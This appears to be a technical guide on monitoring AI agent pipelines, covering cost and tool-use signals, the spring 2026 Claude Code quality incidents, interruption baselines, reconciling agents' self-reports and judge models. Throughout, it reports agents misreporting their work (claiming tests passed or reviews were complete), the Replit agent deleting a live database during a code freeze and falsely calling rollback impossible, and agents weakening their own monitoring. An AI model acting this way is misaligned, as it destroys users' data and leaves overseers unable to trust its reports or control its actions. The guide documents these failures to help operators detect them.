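A twofold difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive of four runs suggests a standard deviation of about a third of the mean. Detecting a 25% rise in cost then takes about 28 runs before the change and 28 after (7.84 × 2 × (0.333 / 0.25)² ≈ 28).

Without suitable canaries, the operator can compare other evidence:

| Evidence | Suggests harder tasks | Suggests a fault |
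|---|---|---|
| Cost within each kind of task | Unchanged, with more of the expensive kinds | Higher |
| Extra calls | Open new files or run new searches | Repeat earlier calls and get the same results |
| Extra handoffs | Carry new parts of the task | Return the same part again and again |
| Start of the rise | Coincides with new kinds of request | Coincides with a new prompt, model or tool |

A confirmed fault of this kind does not establish degradation, because an agent that reads every file twice may still deliver sound work at double the price. The operator has to check a sample of results before concluding that quality has fallen.

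Alerts should also cover unusually low values. If the reviewer normally reads about 95,000 tokens for a change of a certain size and one day reads 20,000, it has probably stopped reading the whole change. Total cost will fall and tasks will finish sooner, so an alert set only for high cost won't fire.

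## Tool-use patterns and human interruptions

Token counts measure how much an agent read, but not whether it read a file before changing it. Four other signals track how agents work and how often people interrupt them.

| Signal | Definition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | File reads divided by file edits | Tool names |
| Edits to unread files | Share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read | Tool names and file paths |
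| Self-reversals | Phrases such as "oh wait" in which the agent contradicts itself, per 1,000 tool calls | The agent's text |
| Interruptions | Times a person stops the agent while it is working, per 1,000 tool calls | A log of user actions |

Default traces include tool names but not file paths or the agent's text, so many operators can plot only the first signal unless they change their settings.

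In a multi-agent pipeline, the operator also has to decide which agents' reads count when classifying an edit as blind. If a research subagent reads a file and passes its contents to a coder, the coder's edit to that file is not blind, even though the coder's own spans contain no read.

Counting tool calls by name can also mislead. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared the same model in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. Claude Opus 4.7 used the dedicated reading tool for 90.5% of its reads in Claude Code but for only 5.5% in a general-purpose harness, where it mostly read files through shell commands. An operator who counted only calls to the dedicated tool would think the agent had almost stopped reading.

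### How much the ratio varies without a fault

Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 runs on coding tasks. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three of six measures of working style, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring. When they split a single agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed this much in less than 1% of cases. An agent's working style is therefore stable enough for an operator to notice a change in it, but agents with very different styles can be equally successful.

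Dividing the share of actions that read files by the share that change them gives a rough figure for reads per edit:

| Agent | Reading | Changing | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, general harness | 32.3% | 12.7% | 2.54 |
| Opus 4.7, general harness | 28.4% | 15.9% | 1.79 |
| Opus 4.8, general harness | 25.8% | 16.1% | 1.60 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code, low effort | 23.2% | 19.9% | 1.17 |
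| Opus 4.8, Claude Code, medium effort | 24.3% | 18.0% | 1.35 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code, high effort | 23.9% | 17.1% | 1.40 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code, extra-high effort | 25.2% | 15.4% | 1.64 |

The effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Lowering effort from high to medium barely changes the number of reads per edit, but upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 reduces that number by more than a third. An alert on reads per edit would probably go off after such an upgrade even if the work had improved.

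Some evidence links reading before editing to better results. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). The agents they examined more closely started the same way whether the change was small or large. A run of bigger tasks should therefore not shift the signal much, which helps its specificity.

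However, the 19 agents ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, so reading first may partly reflect a newer model. The study also compared different agents, not one agent before and after a fault. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that, for most models, opening more files was associated with success only up to a point, and with struggling beyond it.

An operator can also make these signals less informative by turning them into rules. If the pipeline refuses edits to unread files, the share of such edits drops to zero, and an agent may open a file only to be allowed to edit it.

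### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
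| Fault in the clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the model was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later said that lowering the default was the wrong tradeoff.

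The instruction to write less came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. This instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Together with other prompt changes, it made the code worse.

The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The fault worked like this:

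1. A user left a session idle for more than an hour and then came back.
2. Claude Code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning, which it was supposed to do only once.
3. Because of a bug, it did the same on every later turn until the session ended.
4. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a tool call, that started a new turn, and the reasoning behind the current work disappeared too.

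The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

Anthropic believes the same bug made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each conversation so that the next request doesn't have to process it all again. A request can reuse the copy only up to the first point where the two differ. Deleting reasoning once after an hour of inactivity caused no extra cache misses, because the copy had already expired. But the bug deleted reasoning on every turn, which kept changing the conversation and made requests repeatedly miss the cache.

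If input tokens cost $15 per million, or $1.50 per million when read from the cache, a turn with a 200,000-token conversation costs $0.30 if all of it is cached and $3.00 if none is. The number of tokens is the same in both cases, but an operator can catch a caching fault by plotting the share of input tokens that come from the cache.

### What missed the faults, and what found them

The caching fault got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and daily use by Anthropic's staff, many of whom used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

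Old sessions are ordinary for some people, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open sessions on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. A canary task that always starts a fresh session could not have triggered the bug. If real users resume sessions after a long pause, at least one canary should too.

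Anthropic later reran its code review tool on the faulty change. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. One bug is too little evidence to rank the two reviewers, but the result shows that a reviewer may need to see code outside the change.

The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 runs with the instruction and 2,900 without, by the earlier formula.

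Users noticed the problem before tests detected it, as the reader of Wu's assistant usually had. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. Anthropic says it was able to find the causes because people sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

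Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and will gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### One user's logs

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic came in early April. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page with an analysis of months of logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also credits the analysis to Laurenzo.

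Laurenzo may not have written the report in the complaint. A GitHub user called benvanik posted a version with the same totals, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Its introduction describes the analysis as Claude's work on benvanik's own data, and its closing note, signed by Claude Opus 4.6, calls the user "Ben". On Hacker News, someone who linked to another of benvanik's files claimed to have written the report in the complaint. Most likely, Laurenzo filed the complaint, benvanik supplied the logs and directed the analysis, and Claude wrote it.

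The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four software projects, with 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb ("good") | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar ("degraded") | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6–2.0 (weekly figures) |
| Edits to unread files | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Self-reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
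| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Whole-file rewrites, share of changes | 4.9% | Not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |

Every row changed in the direction that hastier work would produce. The ratio of all research, including searches, to all changes also fell, from 8.7 to 2.8, so the agents had not simply replaced reading with searching. According to benvanik, the consequences included new code inserted between a comment and the function it described, and violations of naming rules that the model had in its context.

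### How good was the good period?

The baseline covers only a small amount of work. In the analysis, 72 edits to unread files made up 6.2% of edits in the good period, which implies only about 1,160 edits in two weeks. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for 8–23 March. The good period also had roughly 16,000 tool calls, so its interruption rate of 0.9 per 1,000 means about 15 interruptions.

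Chance alone would not produce differences this large. With 1,160 independent edits, the standard error of the 6.2% figure is about 0.7 percentage points, and the figure rose to 33.7%. However, the baseline is too small to show whether those two weeks were typical. Reads per edit were already unstable within them, at 21.8 in the first few days, 6.3 in the next week and 5.2 in the week after. Older logs might have settled this, but Claude had deleted those from January.

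The work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects, and subagents, whose work included research and code review, made 26% of the month's requests. If the analysis counted only the editing agent's own reads, handing research to subagents would lower reads per edit and raise the share of edits to unread files, even if every agent worked as carefully as before.

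The cost figures are weaker still. The analysis reports 1,498 model requests in February and 119,341 in March, and a 122-fold rise in estimated cost, much of which it attributes to wasted work. But it also lists 5,608 user prompts in February. A prompt normally triggers at least one request, so the February request count must be far too low.

Another of benvanik's signals came from a script that searched the model's closing messages for more than 30 phrases, such as "known limitation" and "should I continue", and made the model keep working when it found one. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and, according to the analysis, never before. He wrote it because of the behaviour, so the earlier zero may mean only that no such script was running. Even a search of the old logs would be biased, because he added each phrase after an incident in which the model had used it, and phrases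 collected from March's failures will match March better than February.

The totals don't agree either, since the breakdown by phrase type adds up to 149 and the daily counts add up to 176. A fairer comparison would have a person read random messages from both periods without knowing their dates.

### A change in behaviour and its cause

Even with these weaknesses, the logs are good evidence that the agents were working differently in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence of why. By the last week of February, reads per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 3.2, about three-quarters of the full drop to 2.0, and the first of Anthropic's three changes did not come until 4 March.

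| Possible cause | Date | Fit with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and its adaptive thinking | 9 February | Comes after the early fall from 21.8 to 6.3, but just before the one from 5.2 to 2.8 |
| More agents at once | Early March | Too late for the first fall, but could explain some of the later one |
| Medium default effort | 4 March | Comes after most of the fall |
| Hidden reasoning | 5–12 March | Comes after most of the fall |
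| Caching fault | 26 March | Covers only the last seven days |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | Comes after the logs end |

The analysis attributes the degradation to the model reasoning less. Claude Code began hiding reasoning from users in early March, and the share of hidden reasoning blocks passed 50% on 8 March, the day users reported a regression. The analysis estimated the amount of reasoning in each block from the length of a "signature" stored with it, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the visible text. By this estimate, the median block had already shrunk by 67% in late February, before any reasoning was hidden.

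Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, rejected hidden reasoning as the cause, writing that the setting that hides it changes only what users see and "does not impact thinking itself". The setting also leaves reasoning out of locally stored transcripts, which could mislead anyone analysing them. He pointed instead to medium effort and to adaptive thinking, which became the default with Opus 4.6 and lets the model decide how long to think.

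His explanation fits the mid-February dates better, but in the same discussion, a man who identified himself as the report's author said he had seen shallow reasoning with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If he used those settings throughout, neither new default should have affected his sessions. The change of model is a simpler possible explanation. The good period probably includes work by Opus 4.6's predecessor, and the analysis doesn't separate the versions. Badertdinov and Golubev's figures show that a new version can shift reads per edit by itself.

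Interruptions nearly doubled in the last nine days, while reads per edit hardly changed. Seven of those days fell after the caching fault began. A model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning could well be interrupted more often without reading less. But the logs don't record which sessions had been idle for an hour, so this explanation is a guess.

Comparing turns within a session can reveal more about causes than comparing months. Another user sent in five transcripts, and Cherny reported that all of them used high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and soon reported similar failures, though someone else found that it helped greatly. Five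 transcripts are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic's final account does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the users' analysis. InfoQ also reports a complaint, missing from that account, that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that this is visible only in its detailed logs.

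To identify a cause, an operator needs to change one thing and hold the rest constant, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from the prompt. The operator of the example pipeline could run the same tasks with the old and new effort settings and compare the reads per edit and the results. This is much easier if every trace records how long the session had been idle and the model, effort setting and harness version for each agent, including subagents. With those fields, sessions resumed after an hour idle could have stood out within days of 26 March.

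### Interruptions need a baseline for each user

Interruption rates depend on users' habits as well as on the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

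Experienced users also let the agent act without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th session, compared with roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

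A change in the mix of users can therefore look like degradation, just as a change in the mix of tasks can. If experienced users grow from 20% to 60% of a product's turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5.8% to 7.4%, even though the agent works no differently for anyone. Comparing each user with their own past avoids most of this problem. Growing experience is a poor explanation for benvanik's increase, because his rate rose more than twelvefold in two months.

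The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per tool call. If turns average 20 tool calls and people interrupt 5% of turns, there are 2.5 interruptions per 1,000 calls. If turns grow to 50 calls and people still interrupt 5% of turns, the rate drops to 1.0 per 1,000 calls. A per-call rate therefore makes an agent appear to need less correction when it makes more calls per turn, even if the extra calls are useless.

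People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to bad work. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Lower effort could reduce interruptions for slowness while increasing those for mistakes, so the total might stay level. Recording a short reason with each interruption would let the operator tell the two apart.

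Human interventions may be a better signal within a stable group. Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Product changes can make an old baseline useless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most subscription plans would use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve actions, so interruption rates from before that date are no longer a fair comparison. Approval rates were never very sensitive, since users had been approving 97% of requests. Users objected to proposed plans more often, rejecting 39% of them.

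In a pipeline that runs unattended, interruptions fall to zero because nobody is watching. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ similarly said that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline "until 3 tasks downstream". The operator should count interruptions only during supervised work. For unattended work, the nearest equivalents are how often people cancel a task, reopen it or rewrite a change after the merging agent has merged it.

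### Complaints that lead to a trace

Complaints reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they arrive unevenly, and users influence one another. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users had spent weeks swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and theories by mid-April. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power, which the company denied. Once such a theory spreads, people may look harder for mistakes and report ones they would have ignored before. Complaints that follow a popular post are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from people who had not heard of the problem.

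The wording of ordinary prompts could reveal degradation without anyone having to file a report. In benvanik's logs, the share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards, and the ratio of positive to negative words fell from 4.4 to 3.0. These changes are much smaller than the change in interruptions, and users who already believe that the model has declined will probably write more angrily whether or not it has.

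A complaint is most useful when it includes the session's identifier. The user had supplied identifiers for the five transcripts, so Cherny could check their recorded settings and rule out the default effort setting. The example pipeline could store the trace identifier with every spreadsheet it produces. The accountant's complaint about January's total would then lead directly to the task in which coder 1 wrote the refund query.

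## Agents' own reports of their work

The accountant's complaint comes from outside the pipeline. Many dashboard fields come from inside it, because the agents fill them in themselves:

| Field | What an agent might write in the refund task | Record that the agent did not write |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Done" | The merge in the version history |
| Test result | "All 14 tests pass" | The test runner's log |
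| Summary | "Refunds now appear in the monthly export" | The exported spreadsheet |
| Confidence | 95% | The share of earlier "95%" results that passed a check |
| Handoff note | "The query is finished and tested" | The test runner's log for that version of the query |

A dashboard may show agents' reports of their own work beside token counts, which software measures, as if the two were equally reliable. An agent's design can also make its status field useless for detecting failure. In one benchmark that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analyses, two of the four agent designs reported success whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

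Operators need to compare agents' confidence scores with outcomes. If 80 of 100 tasks marked "95%" are sound, the operator should treat that score as 80%. If the agents give almost every task 95%, the operator cannot use the score to tell good results from bad ones.

Claims in handoff notes spread because the next agent usually treats them as fact. For example, a coding agent might write that the tests pass. The planner repeats this in its summary, and the reviewer cites the summary when it approves the change. The trace then contains three statements that the tests pass, all based on the coding agent's note. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

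### False, mistaken and outdated reports

Wrong reports need different remedies depending on what the agent had in front of it when it wrote them.

| Report | Definition | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it | A coder reports that all tests pass after a run with two failures | Compare the report with the log |
| Mistaken | It is wrong, but the agent had no evidence against it | The reviewer reports that the refund query is correct | Test the work itself |
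| Outdated | It was true when the agent wrote it | Coder 2 reports passing tests, then coder 1 changes the query | Repeat the check on the final version |

The definition of a false report follows Smyth and colleagues' definition of an "overclaim". It requires no judgement about intent, which is often impossible to establish. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, found that some reported success after making no progress. Their behaviour was consistent with either misjudging the situation or using the report as a default way to end the task.

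### Six agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Twenty researchers used the agents for two weeks and tried to break them. In several cases, the agents reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise.

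One researcher emailed an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had cut Ash off from the mailbox, so it could no longer check its claim.

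In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file for changes. Ash started two background scripts and announced "Setup Complete!" The scripts were running, but neither had a stopping condition. A list of running processes would still have shown them long after the task closed.

Ash later removed some researchers' names from its memory files after one of them complained, and said the record was gone. The names remained in the still-open conversation. An operator who checked only the memory files would have confirmed the deletion, so a check has to cover every place that holds the data.

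Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur, so the study gives no failure rates. The agents were also an early prototype, and many of the researchers deliberately provoked them.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who had spent nine days building an app with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr's account of the deletion lists 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

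According to Lemkin, the agent's reports were wrong about three things:

- *Data*: NDTV reports his complaint that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.
- *Tests*: he also wrote that it had lied about a unit test.
- *Recovery*: in a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

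The claim about recovery could have done the most lasting damage, because an operator who believed it might have given up on the data. It was also easy to check, since Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback includes database changes. Fortune (2025) leaves open whether the agent invented the answer or did not know about the rollback option. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still described Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes, although he had already posted that the rollback worked.

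When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and, according to Tom's Hardware, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. These answers are also self-reports. No log can confirm that the agent panicked, although a command log can confirm that it ran the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and promised a refund and a postmortem. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Those measures limit what a bad action can destroy, but they don't make the agent's reports more accurate. The allegations about fake data and the unit test come from Lemkin's posts.

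### How often "done" is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured false reports in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight recent models. A database showed whether each task had succeeded. Of 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

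Those percentages apply to tasks already known to have failed. An operator sees only the claim and needs to know how often a claim of success is wrong, which the same data can show:

| Domain | Failures | Failures that the agent reported as success | Success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

(The last column assumes that the agent also reported success in every successful conversation.)

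In the telecom tasks, the simulated user could also check the system's state. That may have discouraged false reports, but telecom was the only such domain, so other differences could explain the low figure.

Smyth and colleagues studied false claims agents make about their own work. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Each task also contained planted defects.

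| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files out and disclosed it | 152 | 77% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80%) were therefore misleading. Agents missed the most defects in the runs where they disclosed their gaps, but the user then knew that somebody needed to finish the review. An operator who rewards agents for reporting "complete" would select against the most useful kind of incomplete report.

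In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them increased the number of reviews that touched every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report omitted the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, that share was higher with subagents than without, so delegation can make the remaining gaps harder to notice.

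These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The researchers made the reviews demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. A model also judged what each final report claimed, although ordinary software measured which files the agent had touched.

Comparisons of such studies should account for their denominators. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. The share of sessions containing an inaccurate self-report may be different.

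Agents can also finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving instead. In a pipeline, such a task would stay open and another agent might repeat it.

### Reconciliation, step by step

Accountants reconcile a company's books by comparing them with the bank's records. The operator of the example pipeline can do the same with agents' reports:

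1. Have each agent put its main claims in fixed fields, such as the number of tests that passed and the version of the code, alongside any written summary.
2. For each claim, choose a record that another program writes, such as the database, the version history or the test runner's log.
3. Match the claim and the record by task and by version.
4. Label the claim confirmed, contradicted, outdated or uncheckable.
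5. Divide the contradicted claims by all the claims checked. The result is the mismatch rate.

Suppose the agents finish 500 tasks in a week and report passing tests for all of them. The test runner records every run, and its log contains the following:

| Log entry | Tasks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A passing run on the merged version | 441 | Confirmed |
| A failing run on the merged version | 9 | Contradicted |
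| No run at all | 15 | Contradicted |
| A passing run, but only on an earlier version | 35 | Outdated |

The mismatch rate is 24 out of 500, or 4.8%. The 15 tasks without a run deserve the closest look, because the agents reported results that no test produced. The 35 outdated claims only need another test run. Detecting a rise in the mismatch rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 claims before the change and 430 after it, by the earlier sample-size formula. At 100 tasks a day, the operator could notice the rise within five days of the change.

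Vague wording can lower the mismatch rate without making reports more accurate. "The tests look fine" is hard to contradict, so the operator should also plot the share of claims that can be checked. An agent that silently skips a file makes no false claim, so the operator needs a list of the required work to catch omissions.

Reconciliation would have missed the refund error, because every claim in those fields would have matched its record. The mismatch rate measures the accuracy of reports, and agents can report faulty work accurately. The operator would have found the error only by checking a claim that the monthly total matched the bank statement.

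The record used to check a claim must also be independent of it. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, two agents received an email saying that an impostor controlled their owner's Discord account. They checked by asking that account, but an impostor using it would have given the same answer. An agent that confirms its report by rereading its own notes makes a similar mistake.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Separate software should therefore write the telemetry and store it where the agents have no permission to change it.

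### Work that leaves no record

Agents' reports on research and advice are harder to check against records because no database shows whether an idea is new or a recommendation is wise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified results.

In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of that paper's gain. Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models' write-ups still implied success.

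The two models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless technique's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms did little, already existed, or both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but the researchers still had to check every result.

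A job scheduler lists every training run, including reruns, so an operator can compare the number of runs with the number in the write-up. No log shows whether a technique is new, so someone who knows the earlier work has to judge that. When agents give advice, the operator can check quotations and figures against their sources and have a person judge a random sample of the recommendations. A low mismatch rate on the figures is weak evidence that the recommendations are sound, because a report with correct figures can still mislead by leaving things out.

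## Scores from models that read the traces

People can review only a small sample of a busy pipeline's work, so many operators have another language model, usually called a judge, read and score the traces.

### From a trace to an alert

Grafana Labs' *Agent Observability FAQ* describes one product that does this. Customers can use built-in evaluators or write their own. An evaluator can be a fixed rule, such as a check that an answer has the required format, or a judge with written instructions, and one evaluation can combine the two.

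In the example pipeline, the operator could set up a judge in four steps:

1. *Sampling*: pick one finished task in ten at random, because every judgement costs at least one more model call.
2. *Rubric*: ask whether the change meets every requirement in the original request, and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".
3. *Score*: store the verdict and the judge's explanation with the trace.
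4. *Alert*: notify someone when the share of "no" verdicts rises clearly above its baseline for that kind of task.

The judge needs the text of prompts and answers, so the operator has to turn on content capture. Grafana's product also records a new agent version when the system prompt changes, so the operator can compare scores from before and after the change. Grafana Labs says the product improves its customers' agents, but whether that holds for a given pipeline depends on how often the judge is right.

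Narrow questions seem to help. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a judge model checks for one possible fault at a time, such as whether an agent deviated from the task's requirements. The judge decides whether the trace supports the claim that the fault occurred, contradicts it or leaves it open. On Aegis-Bench, a collection of multi-agent failures, this raised GPT-4.1's F1 score for naming the type of error from 20.7% to 28.0%. F1 combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) with recall (the share of real faults reported).

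Judges can also find problems that fixed rules miss. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used judges to audit agent runs and flagged 65 unsafe actions. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. In one run that passed its final check, the agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

### Did the run fail?

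A judge can try to detect whether a run failed, identify which agent caused the failure, or find the step where it began. Detecting failure is the easiest of these, but judges still do it poorly on long runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on 600 software-engineering runs, 306 of which had failed. The table shows results for four of the models. Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound runs that it passes. The specificity figures are calculated from the study's precision, recall and run counts.

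| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 45% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 52% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 66% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 83% | 42.8% |
| Flag every run | 100% | 0% | 67.5% |

Only GPT-5.5 did better than flagging every run, and only by 2.4 points. A high F1 is easier to get when most runs have failed. On 721 computer-use runs, three-quarters of which had failed, the judges scored 82–88%, but flagging every run would have scored 86%. An operator should therefore ask for a judge's specificity as well as its F1. Newer versions of these models may do better.

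Part of the difficulty is that the end of a failed run often looks normal. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when taken on its own.

### Which agent, and at which step?

Attribution studies usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund task, coder 1 wrote the wrong query, but the decisive error is the planner's if its instructions left out the bank statement and including it would have led to the right query.

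*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. At best, the model judges it tested named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The three human experts who labeled the failures took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were still unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. In TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, models must find every error instead of a single decisive one. According to *CatchBench* (2026), TRAIL has 148 traces with 841 errors, or nearly six per trace.

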